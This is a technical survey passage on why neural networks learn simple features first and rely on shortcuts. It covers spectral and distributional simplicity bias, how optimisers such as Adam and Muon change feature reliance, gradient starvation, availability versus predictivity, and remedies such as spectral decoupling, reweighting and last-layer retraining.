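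In the kernel regime, the kernel splits possible functions into patterns, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. Under squared error, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. With eigenvalues of 4 and 1, it has learned 99% of the first pattern and 68% of the second by $t = 1.15$. Both start improving immediately, without a plateau. In the two-layer linear example, by contrast, the network had learned about 0.2% of the weak direction when it had learned 90% of the strong one.

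For common architectures, the largest eigenvalues generally belong to low-frequency functions. Networks therefore tend to fit these before high-frequency ones, which researchers call spectral bias. "Frequency" here describes the function from inputs to outputs, not the fineness of detail in a picture. Random weights also favour low frequencies, so initialization and training bias the network in the same direction. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* bases its theorem about shortcut bias on this ordering by eigenvalue.

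### Simple statistics first

For real images and text, researchers have ranked the information in the data by its statistical order, because nobody can list the singular directions of a modern network's task and track when the network learns each one. First-order statistics are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel over all pictures of ships. Second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics describe relationships among three or more pixels and carry information about edges and shapes.

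In 2023 Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt proposed that networks use the statistics of their training data in ascending order, starting with the mean. They called this pattern the distributional simplicity bias. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a single unit trained to separate two classes. At first its decision boundary depends only on the difference between the class means. The boundary then rotates to account for the covariances, and higher-order statistics improve it later.

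In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained larger networks, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, on ordinary images and tested them at intervals on synthetic ones. Some of the synthetic images matched the low-order statistics of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The ones based on CIFAR-10 photographs looked nothing like ships or frogs to a person. Other test images were real photographs with their low-order statistics shifted to match another class.

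Early in training, the networks largely classified both kinds of image by their low-order statistics. After 1,024 steps, one of the convolutional networks assigned more than 40% of the shifted photographs to the class whose means and covariances they had been altered to match. Random guessing would have assigned 10% to that class, and a network that recognised the original objects would have assigned even fewer. Accuracy on images that matched only first-order statistics peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also matched second-order statistics.

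By the end of training, accuracy on the synthetic images had often fallen below chance. The networks had stopped relying on the statistics they used first, at least on the more complex datasets. A trained network therefore won't necessarily rely on a feature it learned early.

In text, the counterparts of low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or fragments of words) and of short token sequences. Belrose and colleagues prove that these frequencies are equivalent to the statistical moments of the encoded text. They generated nonsense text that matched real text in its frequencies of single tokens or adjacent pairs, and measured how well the Pythia language models predicted it at successive points in training. Predictions peaked earlier for the single-token text than for the pair text, then got worse for a while on both. In the larger models they improved again much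 later, apparently because the models had learned to estimate a passage's statistics as they processed it. Changing the random seed made very little difference.

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied interactions among more than two tokens. They built transformers in which the number of layers limits how many tokens can interact. Two layers allow interactions among 3 tokens, four layers among 9, and six among 33. They used these models to generate "clones" of a collection of children's stories. The simplest clone keeps local patterns but doesn't make sense, as in "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

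They then trained a standard transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and tested it on the clones. For roughly the first 6,000 steps, its error was about the same on every clone, which suggests it was using only the simple interactions they had in common. Error on the 3-token clone changed little after 10,000 steps. On the 9-token clone it levelled off around step 30,000, and on the 33-token clone it was still falling at step 100,000. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, showed the same order, although its loss curve had no separate plateaus. The method's weak point is that the sampling procedure may leave traces of the original text in the clones.

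### Pixel correlations before edges

Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) describe the order for images more precisely in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*. An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). In patches of texture, where position hardly matters, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels. The phases carry the higher-order information, including edges. Combining the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph produces an image that looks like a noisy bird.

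Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. When the network first began to improve, it did about equally well on both sets, so it was using only amplitudes. Later its performance on the swapped patches got worse, which means it had begun to use phases. This differs from spectral bias, because the network learned amplitudes before phases regardless of frequency.

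They also proved how hard phases are to learn without help from amplitudes. In their model, inputs have $N$ dimensions with equal variance in every direction, and the two classes share the same mean and covariance. A single unit learns from $n$ examples, seeing each one once. As $N$ grows, it fails to find the informative directions if

$$n \ll N^3$$

and succeeds, given a suitable learning rate, if

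$$n \gg N^3\log^2 N$$

For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, $N$ is 256 and $N^3$ is about 17 million, but the theorem describes only how the requirement scales with $N$ and doesn't give a count for any particular $N$.

The difficulty lies at the start of training, when random weights overlap with an informative direction by only about $1/\sqrt N$. Because the classes have identical means and covariances, the signal in the loss depends on the fourth power of this overlap, which is about $1/N^2$. The slope of the loss is so slight that noise from individual examples hides it for a long time.

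Real networks learn edges much faster than this, and the amplitudes seem to be the reason. In natural images, a few slow waves are much stronger than the rest. When Ricci and colleagues made all the amplitudes in the texture patches equal, learning started considerably later. When they gave both classes the same natural pattern of amplitudes, learning sped up again, even though the amplitudes no longer helped to tell cotton from lace. A deep convolutional network behaved the same way on ImageNet photographs.

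Their explanation is that strong waves direct the network's early growth into a small set of directions that includes the informative phases. They calculate that the number of examples needed could then fall from about $N^3$ to slightly more than $N$. This part is a conjecture, because they derived the average motion of the weights but not the effect of the noise.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds a similar separation in networks that generate data by removing noise. These networks learn pairwise statistics long before higher-order ones. Learning the higher-order statistics takes at least $d^3$ examples in $d$ dimensions if the hidden variables behind the two kinds of statistics are uncorrelated, but the gap narrows if they are correlated. In both settings, the time a network takes to learn a hard feature depends on the easier structure in the data.

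### Changing the optimiser

Almost all of this theory assumes plain gradient descent, but many large models use Adam, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size. A weight with a small but steady gradient then moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. Without the averaging, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient.

Different optimisers can reach different solutions even for a linear classifier. Once the classifier gets every training label right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, so only the direction of the weights settles. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises theorems showing that gradient descent and Adam both maximise the margin, the distance by which the training examples clear the boundary, but under different measures of weight size. For a given margin, gradient descent minimises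 the sum of the squared weights, while Adam minimises the size of the largest weight.

Suppose colour contributes $\pm2$ to the input and shape contributes $\pm1$, and both always match the label. To give every training example a score of 1, the weights must satisfy $2w_{\text{colour}} + w_{\text{shape}} = 1$. Gradient descent tends towards weights of 0.4 for colour and 0.2 for shape, so shape supplies 20% of the score. Adam tends towards a weight of one third for each, so shape supplies 33%. If the cues conflicted, both classifiers would follow colour, but Adam's would do so by a smaller margin.

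Vasudeva and colleagues proved a related difference between gradient descent and Adam for two-layer ReLU networks. In their data, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. Gradient descent aligns all the units along one axis and produces a straight boundary, while the sign-only version of Adam uses both informative dimensions and produces a bent one. The theorems assume unlimited data and a simplified loss, and in experiments with finite data Adam's advantage in accuracy was less than one percentage point.

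The differences were much larger when the training data contained a shortcut. In one experiment, handwritten zeros had a small red patch and ones and twos had a green patch, and the researchers swapped the colours at test time. A network trained with SGD scored 66.6%, and one trained with Adam scored 86%. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

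In another test, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always indicated the correct label, and the digit did so 95% of the time. On the worst-classified group of test images, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Both networks therefore relied heavily on the digit, the less predictive feature, though the network trained with Adam relied on it less. Vasudeva and colleagues add that simple solutions can help when the test data resemble the training data.

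The order of learning persists under Adam. Belrose and colleagues trained most of their image networks with AdamW, a close variant, and still found that the networks learned low-order statistics first. They also trained a network with SGD to check that the result did not depend on the optimiser.

Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, goes further than Adam. It treats the update to each weight matrix as a whole and rescales it so that all its nonzero singular values are approximately 1. Strong and weak directions then grow at the same speed. For an idealised version of Muon on the two-layer linear network, Dragutinović and colleagues give the solution

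$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

With singular values of 4 and 1, both products reach 1 at $t = 1$ under Muon. This completes the weak direction, while the strong one takes until $t = 2$. Plain gradient descent learned 90% of the strong direction at $t = 1.60$ and 90% of the weak one at $t = 5.70$, so Muon reverses the order in which the directions finish. Muon also avoids the saddles, which is a large part of why it is fast.

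Faster learning can hurt generalisation when several tasks share a structure. In one experiment, seven input sources encoded the same four numbers in different ways, and seven output channels had to report the same four answers. Training covered only some combinations of source and channel. The network trained with SGD learned a shared internal code and got the unseen combinations right, while the one trained with an idealised version of Muon memorised the combinations it had seen. In another experiment, small transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes, and only the SGD-trained one handled a step size missing from the training data.

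In the transformer experiment, however, SGD lost its advantage when the researchers switched to the usual classification loss, added layer normalisation or ordinary feedforward layers, or made the attention heads smaller. These choices are standard in large language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about how Muon affects such models.

### Why two optimiser studies disagree about shortcuts

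Dragutinović and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position depended on the digit. The digit's shape and the pixel's position each predicted the label perfectly. For testing, the researchers removed the pixel or moved it to the position used for a different digit.

The networks were trained on identical data but came to rely on different features. When shape and pixel conflicted, the SGD network's answers more often matched the shape, while the Muon network's more often matched the pixel. The SGD network's reliance on shape was stable over a run ten times as long. Simple classifiers could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network throughout training, so the optimiser had changed the balance between the features without eliminating either.

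The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness. On digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. Adam also did worse than SGD in the original version of the test.

This seems to contradict Vasudeva and colleagues, who found that Adam resisted shortcuts better than SGD. Most of the disagreement comes from which feature was stronger in the data, because SGD concentrates on the feature it picks up most readily. In the coloured-patch and digit-photograph tests, that feature was the shortcut, so this tendency did harm. When the pixel was faint, the digit's shape was stronger, so SGD favoured the core feature. Adam and Muon spread learning more evenly, which is an advantage over SGD when the strongest feature is a shortcut but a disadvantage when it is the core feature.

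The two meanings of "simple" add to the confusion. A pixel in a fixed position is a simpler cue than a handwritten digit in the sense that a shorter rule describes it. But a faint pixel contributes little to the input-output correlation, which sets the speed of learning in the linear theory. The theory is only an analogy here, since a linear network would treat a digit and its matching pixel as one direction, but it correctly suggests that brightening the pixel should remove SGD's advantage.

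A difference in predictivity does not explain the disagreement. When Dragutinović and colleagues put the pixel in only 90% or 95% of the training images, SGD again did better with faint pixels and lost more accuracy than Muon or Adam as the pixel became brighter. Their comparison by peak accuracy does make every optimiser look better than it would in practice, because finding the peak requires test images in which the shortcut is missing or misleading, and a designer who doesn't know about the shortcut would have none.

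## How networks choose between features that both predict the label

The networks trained on digits with an extra pixel used both cues to some extent, and the choice of optimiser affected only how much they relied on each. In an older experiment, one of two cues had no measurable effect on the networks' answers.

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made 50,000 training images by joining MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Teney and colleagues later adapted this design.

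To measure reliance on the digits, the researchers randomly swapped the digit halves between test images and left the photographs in place, so the digits no longer predicted the label. They then swapped the photographs and left the digits in place to measure reliance on the photographs. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a network ranks every image of one class above every image of the other, and about 0.5 when it ranks them no better than chance.

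| Network | Digits shuffled | Photographs shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the photographs also left the distribution of the networks' output scores essentially unchanged. A small contribution from the photographs might not have changed the networks' accuracy, but it should have shifted their scores.

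GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy using only the photographs, which shows that they were not too hard to learn. But that figure also means the digit was a slightly more accurate cue in practice, so this experiment does not fully separate how easy a cue is to learn from how accurately it predicts the label.

In one synthetic dataset, each input was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was usually negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single threshold could classify most examples. In a tenth of the examples, it fell in a narrow band around zero where the classes overlapped, which limited its accuracy to 95%. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the label perfectly, but the classes alternated across seven bands, so a classifier using one of them needed six thresholds. The first number is therefore the simplest feature, if simplicity is measured by how few linear pieces a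 classifier needs.

Networks trained on the 49 harder numbers alone got every test example right. Networks trained with the noisy, simple number as well scored about 95% and relied on that number exclusively. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks had probably memorised many of the examples that the simple number left ambiguous, although any one of the other 49 numbers would have been enough to classify them all correctly.

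Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for the early training of a network with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended it to a broad family of datasets in which the features vary independently within each class. If a single threshold on one feature separates the classes by a wide enough margin, and every other feature needs a more complicated boundary, the trained network depends only on the first feature, however many others there are. The proof covers infinitely wide networks that learn internal features and assumes that training converges.

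Morwani and colleagues define simplicity bias in a way that also applies to real data. A network has this bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the input, even though a second network could classify well using only the remaining directions. They found this bias in networks trained on ordinary photographs and on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

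### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) argues that a network can leave predictive features unused because learning one feature removes the error needed to learn the others.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows the mechanism. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let colour enter the input as $ay$ and shape as $y$, and start both weights at zero. The score in favour of the correct label is $m = a\,w_{\text{colour}} + w_{\text{shape}}$, and the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

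$$\frac{dw_{\text{colour}}}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_{\text{shape}}}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Both rates include the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Here colour and shape share one label, so any error that colour removes is no longer available to train shape. In the two-layer linear network with targets of 4 and 1, each feature had its own target, so learning one did not change the other's error.

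Colour's weight stays at $a$ times shape's weight throughout, which gives the solution

$$m + e^{m} = 1 + (a^2+1)\,t$$

At $t = 20$ the results are:

| Strength of colour ($a$) | Probability still on the wrong label | Weight on shape | Shape's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no colour cue) | 5.2% | 2.90 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.34 | 6% |

Shape is equally predictive in all three rows. The example fits Pezeshki and colleagues' definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. They prove that starvation happens in the kernel regime when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. The proof assumes two classes, a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and only a slight overlap between the features. Their theory is about the logistic loss, but squared error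 would have a similar effect in this example because its slope also shrinks as the score approaches its target.

In a small experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescents of points. When the crescents interlocked, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When they were moved just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them with a margin of 0.1, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and drew a nearly straight boundary very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

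The remaining prediction error is also a factor in the equations for larger models. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes a classifier for scanned tissue slides in which one branch uses the tissue's composition and another uses its spatial layout. The gradient that reaches the spatial branch contains this error. The gradient decayed when the researchers trained both branches together and rebounded when they trained them in steps.

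Both cues were perfect in the colour example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with a shortcut that is sometimes wrong. The core feature has strength $\beta_c$ and always matches the label, while the shortcut has strength $\beta_s$ and matches with probability $p$. At the start of training, the shortcut's weight grows faster if

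$$\beta_s(2p-1) > \beta_c$$

A shortcut that is right 95% of the time therefore needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, and one that is right 75% of the time needs to be twice as strong. A linear classifier would eventually correct this, because the examples on which the shortcut is wrong keep producing large errors and the margin is widest when the shortcut's weight is zero. A large network can instead reduce those errors by memorising the examples.

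### Separating predictivity from availability

"Strength" in these accounts mixes a feature's predictivity with its availability. Hermann and colleagues criticised the theory of gradient starvation for this and built datasets in which they could set the two separately.

They start from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Given a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, they draw the pair from a bell-shaped distribution:

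$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right)$$

A larger $\mu_i$ moves the two classes further apart along feature $i$, and $\sigma_{sc}$ sets how far the two features vary together within a class. Predictivity is the probability that a feature's sign matches the label:

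$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big) = \tfrac12\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

A $\mu_i$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a $\mu_i$ of 1.04 gives 85%.

The network never receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $a_i$ is the feature's amplification, the first of two ways to change availability. Raising it is like making a cue brighter or repeating it across more of the image, and it leaves predictivity alone. The second way is nesting, in which the researchers pass a feature's contribution through several random tanh layers before adding it to the input. The information survives, but a network has to undo more layers to recover it.

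Some use of the shortcut is correct, since it does carry information. With $\sigma_{sc} = 0.6$ and predictivities of 85% for the shortcut and 90% for the core feature, the best possible classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure a model's reliance on the shortcut and subtract the reliance of this optimal classifier:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

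$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

The sums run over $n = 900$ test points on an even grid of $z_s$ and $z_c$ values, and $\hat y_i$ is 1 if the model assigns point $i$ to the positive class and 0 otherwise. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, $-1$ for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally.

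When both features had 90% predictivity, eight-layer networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one example, the shortcut bias was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Networks with linear units had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. As expected, networks also favoured features nested behind few layers over those nested behind many.

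The image version was the circle-and-square experiment mentioned earlier. The objects' colours encoded the two hidden numbers, and their size replaced amplification. The shortcut bias of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, increased as the circle grew from one to five times the square's area. The result for a less predictive circle came from images in which the circle had four times the square's area. Networks may use backgrounds so readily partly because backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects in front of them.

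On Waterbirds, where the bird matched the label 99% of the time, ResNet-18 depended on the background far more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all raised accuracy on images where the bird and background did not match. These changes also affected a network pretrained on ImageNet. But the optimal classifier is given correct labels for bird and background, while a network has to learn to recognise both from about a thousand images. "Availability" here covers anything that makes the bird hard to recognise, including a shortage of examples.

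Paren tested the trade-off with a much wider gap in predictivity. Each input contained five weak features that matched the label 60% of the time and a strong one that always matched it. All six were parities, and the weak ones used only two to six bits. With 8,000 training examples, a plain feedforward network and a transformer both had trouble using the strong feature once it was ten bits long, unless the weak ones had only two bits. Without the weak features, both architectures learned 16-bit parities from the same number of examples. The extra input bits may explain some of this difference, because they make memorisation easier. Across Paren's experiments, transformers performed better than feedforward networks when predictivity was low and worse when availability was low, but they had about 35 times as many weights.

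### What the kernel theorem proves

Hermann and colleagues also derived a shortcut bias mathematically. They treat a very wide two-layer network as a kernel method, so the function it learns is a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions. They then multiply one feature's amplification by a factor $b_i$ and measure the alignment between the new function and the old one, which is 1 if the two differ only in overall size. The sensitivity $\zeta_i$ is a derivative of the alignment with respect to $b_i$ at $b_i = 1$. A network has an availability bias if it is more sensitive to the more amplified feature.

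For a linear network, both sensitivities are equal at every order of derivative and for every choice of amplification. For a ReLU network, the first eight derivatives are equal, and the ninth gives

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670}{\lVert A\mu\rVert^{18}}\,(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\big)$$

where $\lVert A\mu\rVert^2 = a_1^2\mu_1^2 + a_2^2\mu_2^2$. Only the last bracket can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and $\mu$. If the features are equally predictive, that is always the more amplified one. A feature with 85% predictivity overtakes one with 90% once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large.

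Besides assuming infinite width, the derivation approximates the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic one and assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The evidence that the bias is large comes from the experiments.

The linear half of the theorem is weaker than it sounds. Under these assumptions a linear kernel has only one eigenfunction, so rescaling a feature can change the size of the network's output but not its form, and both sensitivities are zero. But that eigenfunction already favours the amplified feature, because it weights each hidden number in proportion to $a_i^2\mu_i$.

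A better explanation for the linear networks' lack of shortcut bias in the experiments is that they minimised squared error on overlapping classes. Only one set of weights is best in that case, and a linear network can cancel any amplification of a cue by shrinking the matching weight. When both cues predict the label perfectly, many sets of weights fit the data, and gradient descent on the logistic loss favours the larger cue, as the colour example shows. Linear networks therefore lack a shortcut bias only for some losses and some data.

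*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* objects to the assumption that each class is tightly clustered, calling it "somewhat risky" for real data. In its analysis, a linear network trained with squared error gives the direction of cluster $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

up to a sign for the class, if the cluster centres are at right angles to one another. Here $\pi_k$ is the share of examples in the cluster, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that a cluster of typical examples holds 40% of the data, a cluster of exceptions holds 10%, and both centres are at distance 2. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.50 and 0.49. If it is 1, they are 0.31 and 0.14. Scatter within the clusters thus lets the majority dominate a linear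 network, an effect that disappears when the variance is assumed to be tiny.

These weights also give the lowest squared error that a linear model can achieve on the training data. Hermann and colleagues count a preference as a bias only if it departs from an optimal classifier, so by their standard this one might not be a bias. It would still be a problem for someone who needs the model to work on the exceptions.

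### When the easy feature is the right one

Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. If every future position also has an arrow, following arrows is the better choice, because it is reliable and leaves little room for overfitting. If the arrows disappear, a network that learned only to follow them is useless. In their view, the harm comes from failing to learn chess as well, not from learning to follow the arrows.

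A preference for simple rules often helps. Paren's networks learned the correct parity from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings, although a lookup table would have fitted the training set equally well. Chang and colleagues found that image classifiers tended to do best when the strength of their simplicity bias suited the task. The amount of data also matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe conditions in which more examples rule out a trivial shortcut, and others in which they let a network learn a complex but unreliable cue.

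Relying on the easy feature can also lower accuracy when the training and test data come from the same distribution. In the synthetic data of Shah and colleagues, it lowered the networks' accuracy on new examples by five percentage points. That is a clear failure of the training procedure, because a better rule was available and the training data supported it.

Many benchmarks for shortcut learning give less clear evidence of inductive bias. In Colored MNIST, a network has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% at test time. An ordinary network relies heavily on colour and scores 23.7% on the test. Because colour was the better predictor in training, this score is not evidence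 of an inductive bias towards colour.

### Reducing the preference

Shah and colleagues tried two obvious remedies: averaging several independently trained networks, and adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training inputs. Both made the models somewhat more robust, but the models still ignored the complex features.

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

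$$L = \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2$$

where $\hat y_i$ is now the network's raw score for example $i$. In their kernel analysis, this removes the terms through which one feature's progress slows another's. It raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, it did as badly as the ordinary network (9.4%), though with less confidence, and when digits were present their shape usually outweighed the colour.

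The CelebA task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. A variant of spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. These gains depended on careful tuning, and the tuning for Colored MNIST used the test data. The penalty would also leave the balance unchanged in the two-weight colour example, because it acts on each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proves that shortcuts can still dominate a linear network under this kind of penalty.

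Most recent methods look for the training examples on which the shortcut fails and give them more weight. Researchers usually judge these methods by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any predefined group, such as waterbirds on land. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes how the methods differ in the group labels they require. Some need a label for every training image, some need labels only for a validation set, and some need none. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) needed group labels.

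*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents a method that needs group labels only for validation. On Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, it had the best worst-group accuracy among methods with the same information, and it matched or beat several that used group labels for the whole training set. It weights individual images instead of whole groups, so a typical image with an ambiguous background can also get more weight.

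*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses memorisation to find the images that the shortcut gets wrong, without needing group labels. A fully trained network classifies most images with a shared rule based on the shortcut and memorises the exceptions individually. A fixed disturbance to the input changes the network's answers on these exceptions far more often than on other images. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when true group labels were used.

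Reweighting cannot help when the two cues agree on every training image, as in the digit-and-photograph data, because there are no exceptions to upweight. Someone who knows the shortcut can still mark it in the images. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trains networks to base their answers on the right parts of an image, but this depends on identifying the shortcut correctly and obtaining accurate masks. Morwani and colleagues avoid having to identify the shortcut by training a second network on the input directions that the first one did not use. Combining the two networks made the classifier more robust to random noise. If they classify a new image differently, though, the training labels give no reason to trust one over the other.

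## Features a network represents but does not use

Shuffling the photographs in the digit-and-photograph images did not change the networks' answers, so the networks did not rely on the photographs. But this test compares only inputs and outputs, so it cannot show what happened inside the networks. Information about cars and trucks may have disappeared in the early layers, or it may have reached the last layer and received no weight there. In the second case, changing only the last layer's weights would be enough to make the network use that information.

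### Probes, retraining and interventions

Suppose the last hidden layer has one unit for colour, $c$, and one for shape, $s$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The output layer computes the score $2c + 0s$. This network represents both features but uses only colour.

The simple classifier that measures decodability is usually a linear probe, and a probe for shape would always be right in this example. Retraining the last layer replaces the weights 2 and 0 with new ones fitted to images where colour no longer predicts the label, and the new weights would favour shape. Both results would stay the same if the original score had been $0c + 2s$, so neither method measures what the original network used.

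An intervention measures whether the network uses a feature by changing the activations and recording the effect on the output. Switching the shape unit from $+1$ to $-1$ does not change the score, while switching the colour unit reverses the score's sign.

Probes also need a baseline. Even random weights preserve much of the information in the input, so a probe's accuracy on a trained network means little unless it is compared with the probe's accuracy on an untrained one.

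### What training enhances and suppresses

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) compares how easily features can be decoded from a network before and after training. Hermann and Lampinen generated images of single objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and probed the upper layers of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Before training, colour was the easiest feature to decode, then shape, then texture. Training a network to classify images by one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at its ceiling. The other two features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, though probes still did better than chance.

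Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks enhanced whichever feature had been easier to decode before training, which was colour when paired with shape, and shape when paired with texture. When colour and shape both predicted every label, some layers of the trained AlexNet held less decodable information about shape than they had with random weights.

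In another experiment, the inputs were 32 bits. A linear rule on half of the bits defined an easy feature, and an exclusive-or rule on the other half defined a hard feature that matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. However, a probe could decode a single input bit from either half with about 80% accuracy, whether or not the network was using that half's feature. The network had therefore partly retained the bits needed to compute the hard feature, even when it had not combined them.

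Probing an untrained network takes little compute and gives a guess about which feature will dominate after training. Paren lists decodability before training among the competing definitions of a "simple" feature. The guess can be wrong, because later work found networks that represent a harder feature more strongly than an easier one.

### Retraining the last layer

Networks often represent more information about the core feature than their predictions suggest. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

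| Background matched in training | Ordinary images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

A network trained only on Waterbirds images that showed each bird against its usual background was less than 50% accurate on its worst group of images with backgrounds, but it recognised the birds well when the background was removed. On this dataset, the score for a class was roughly the sum of the scores for the background alone and the bird alone, so a misleading background could outweigh a bird that the network had recognised.

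Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the last layer, training the new one on a small held-out set in which all combinations of bird and background were equally common. On the standard dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

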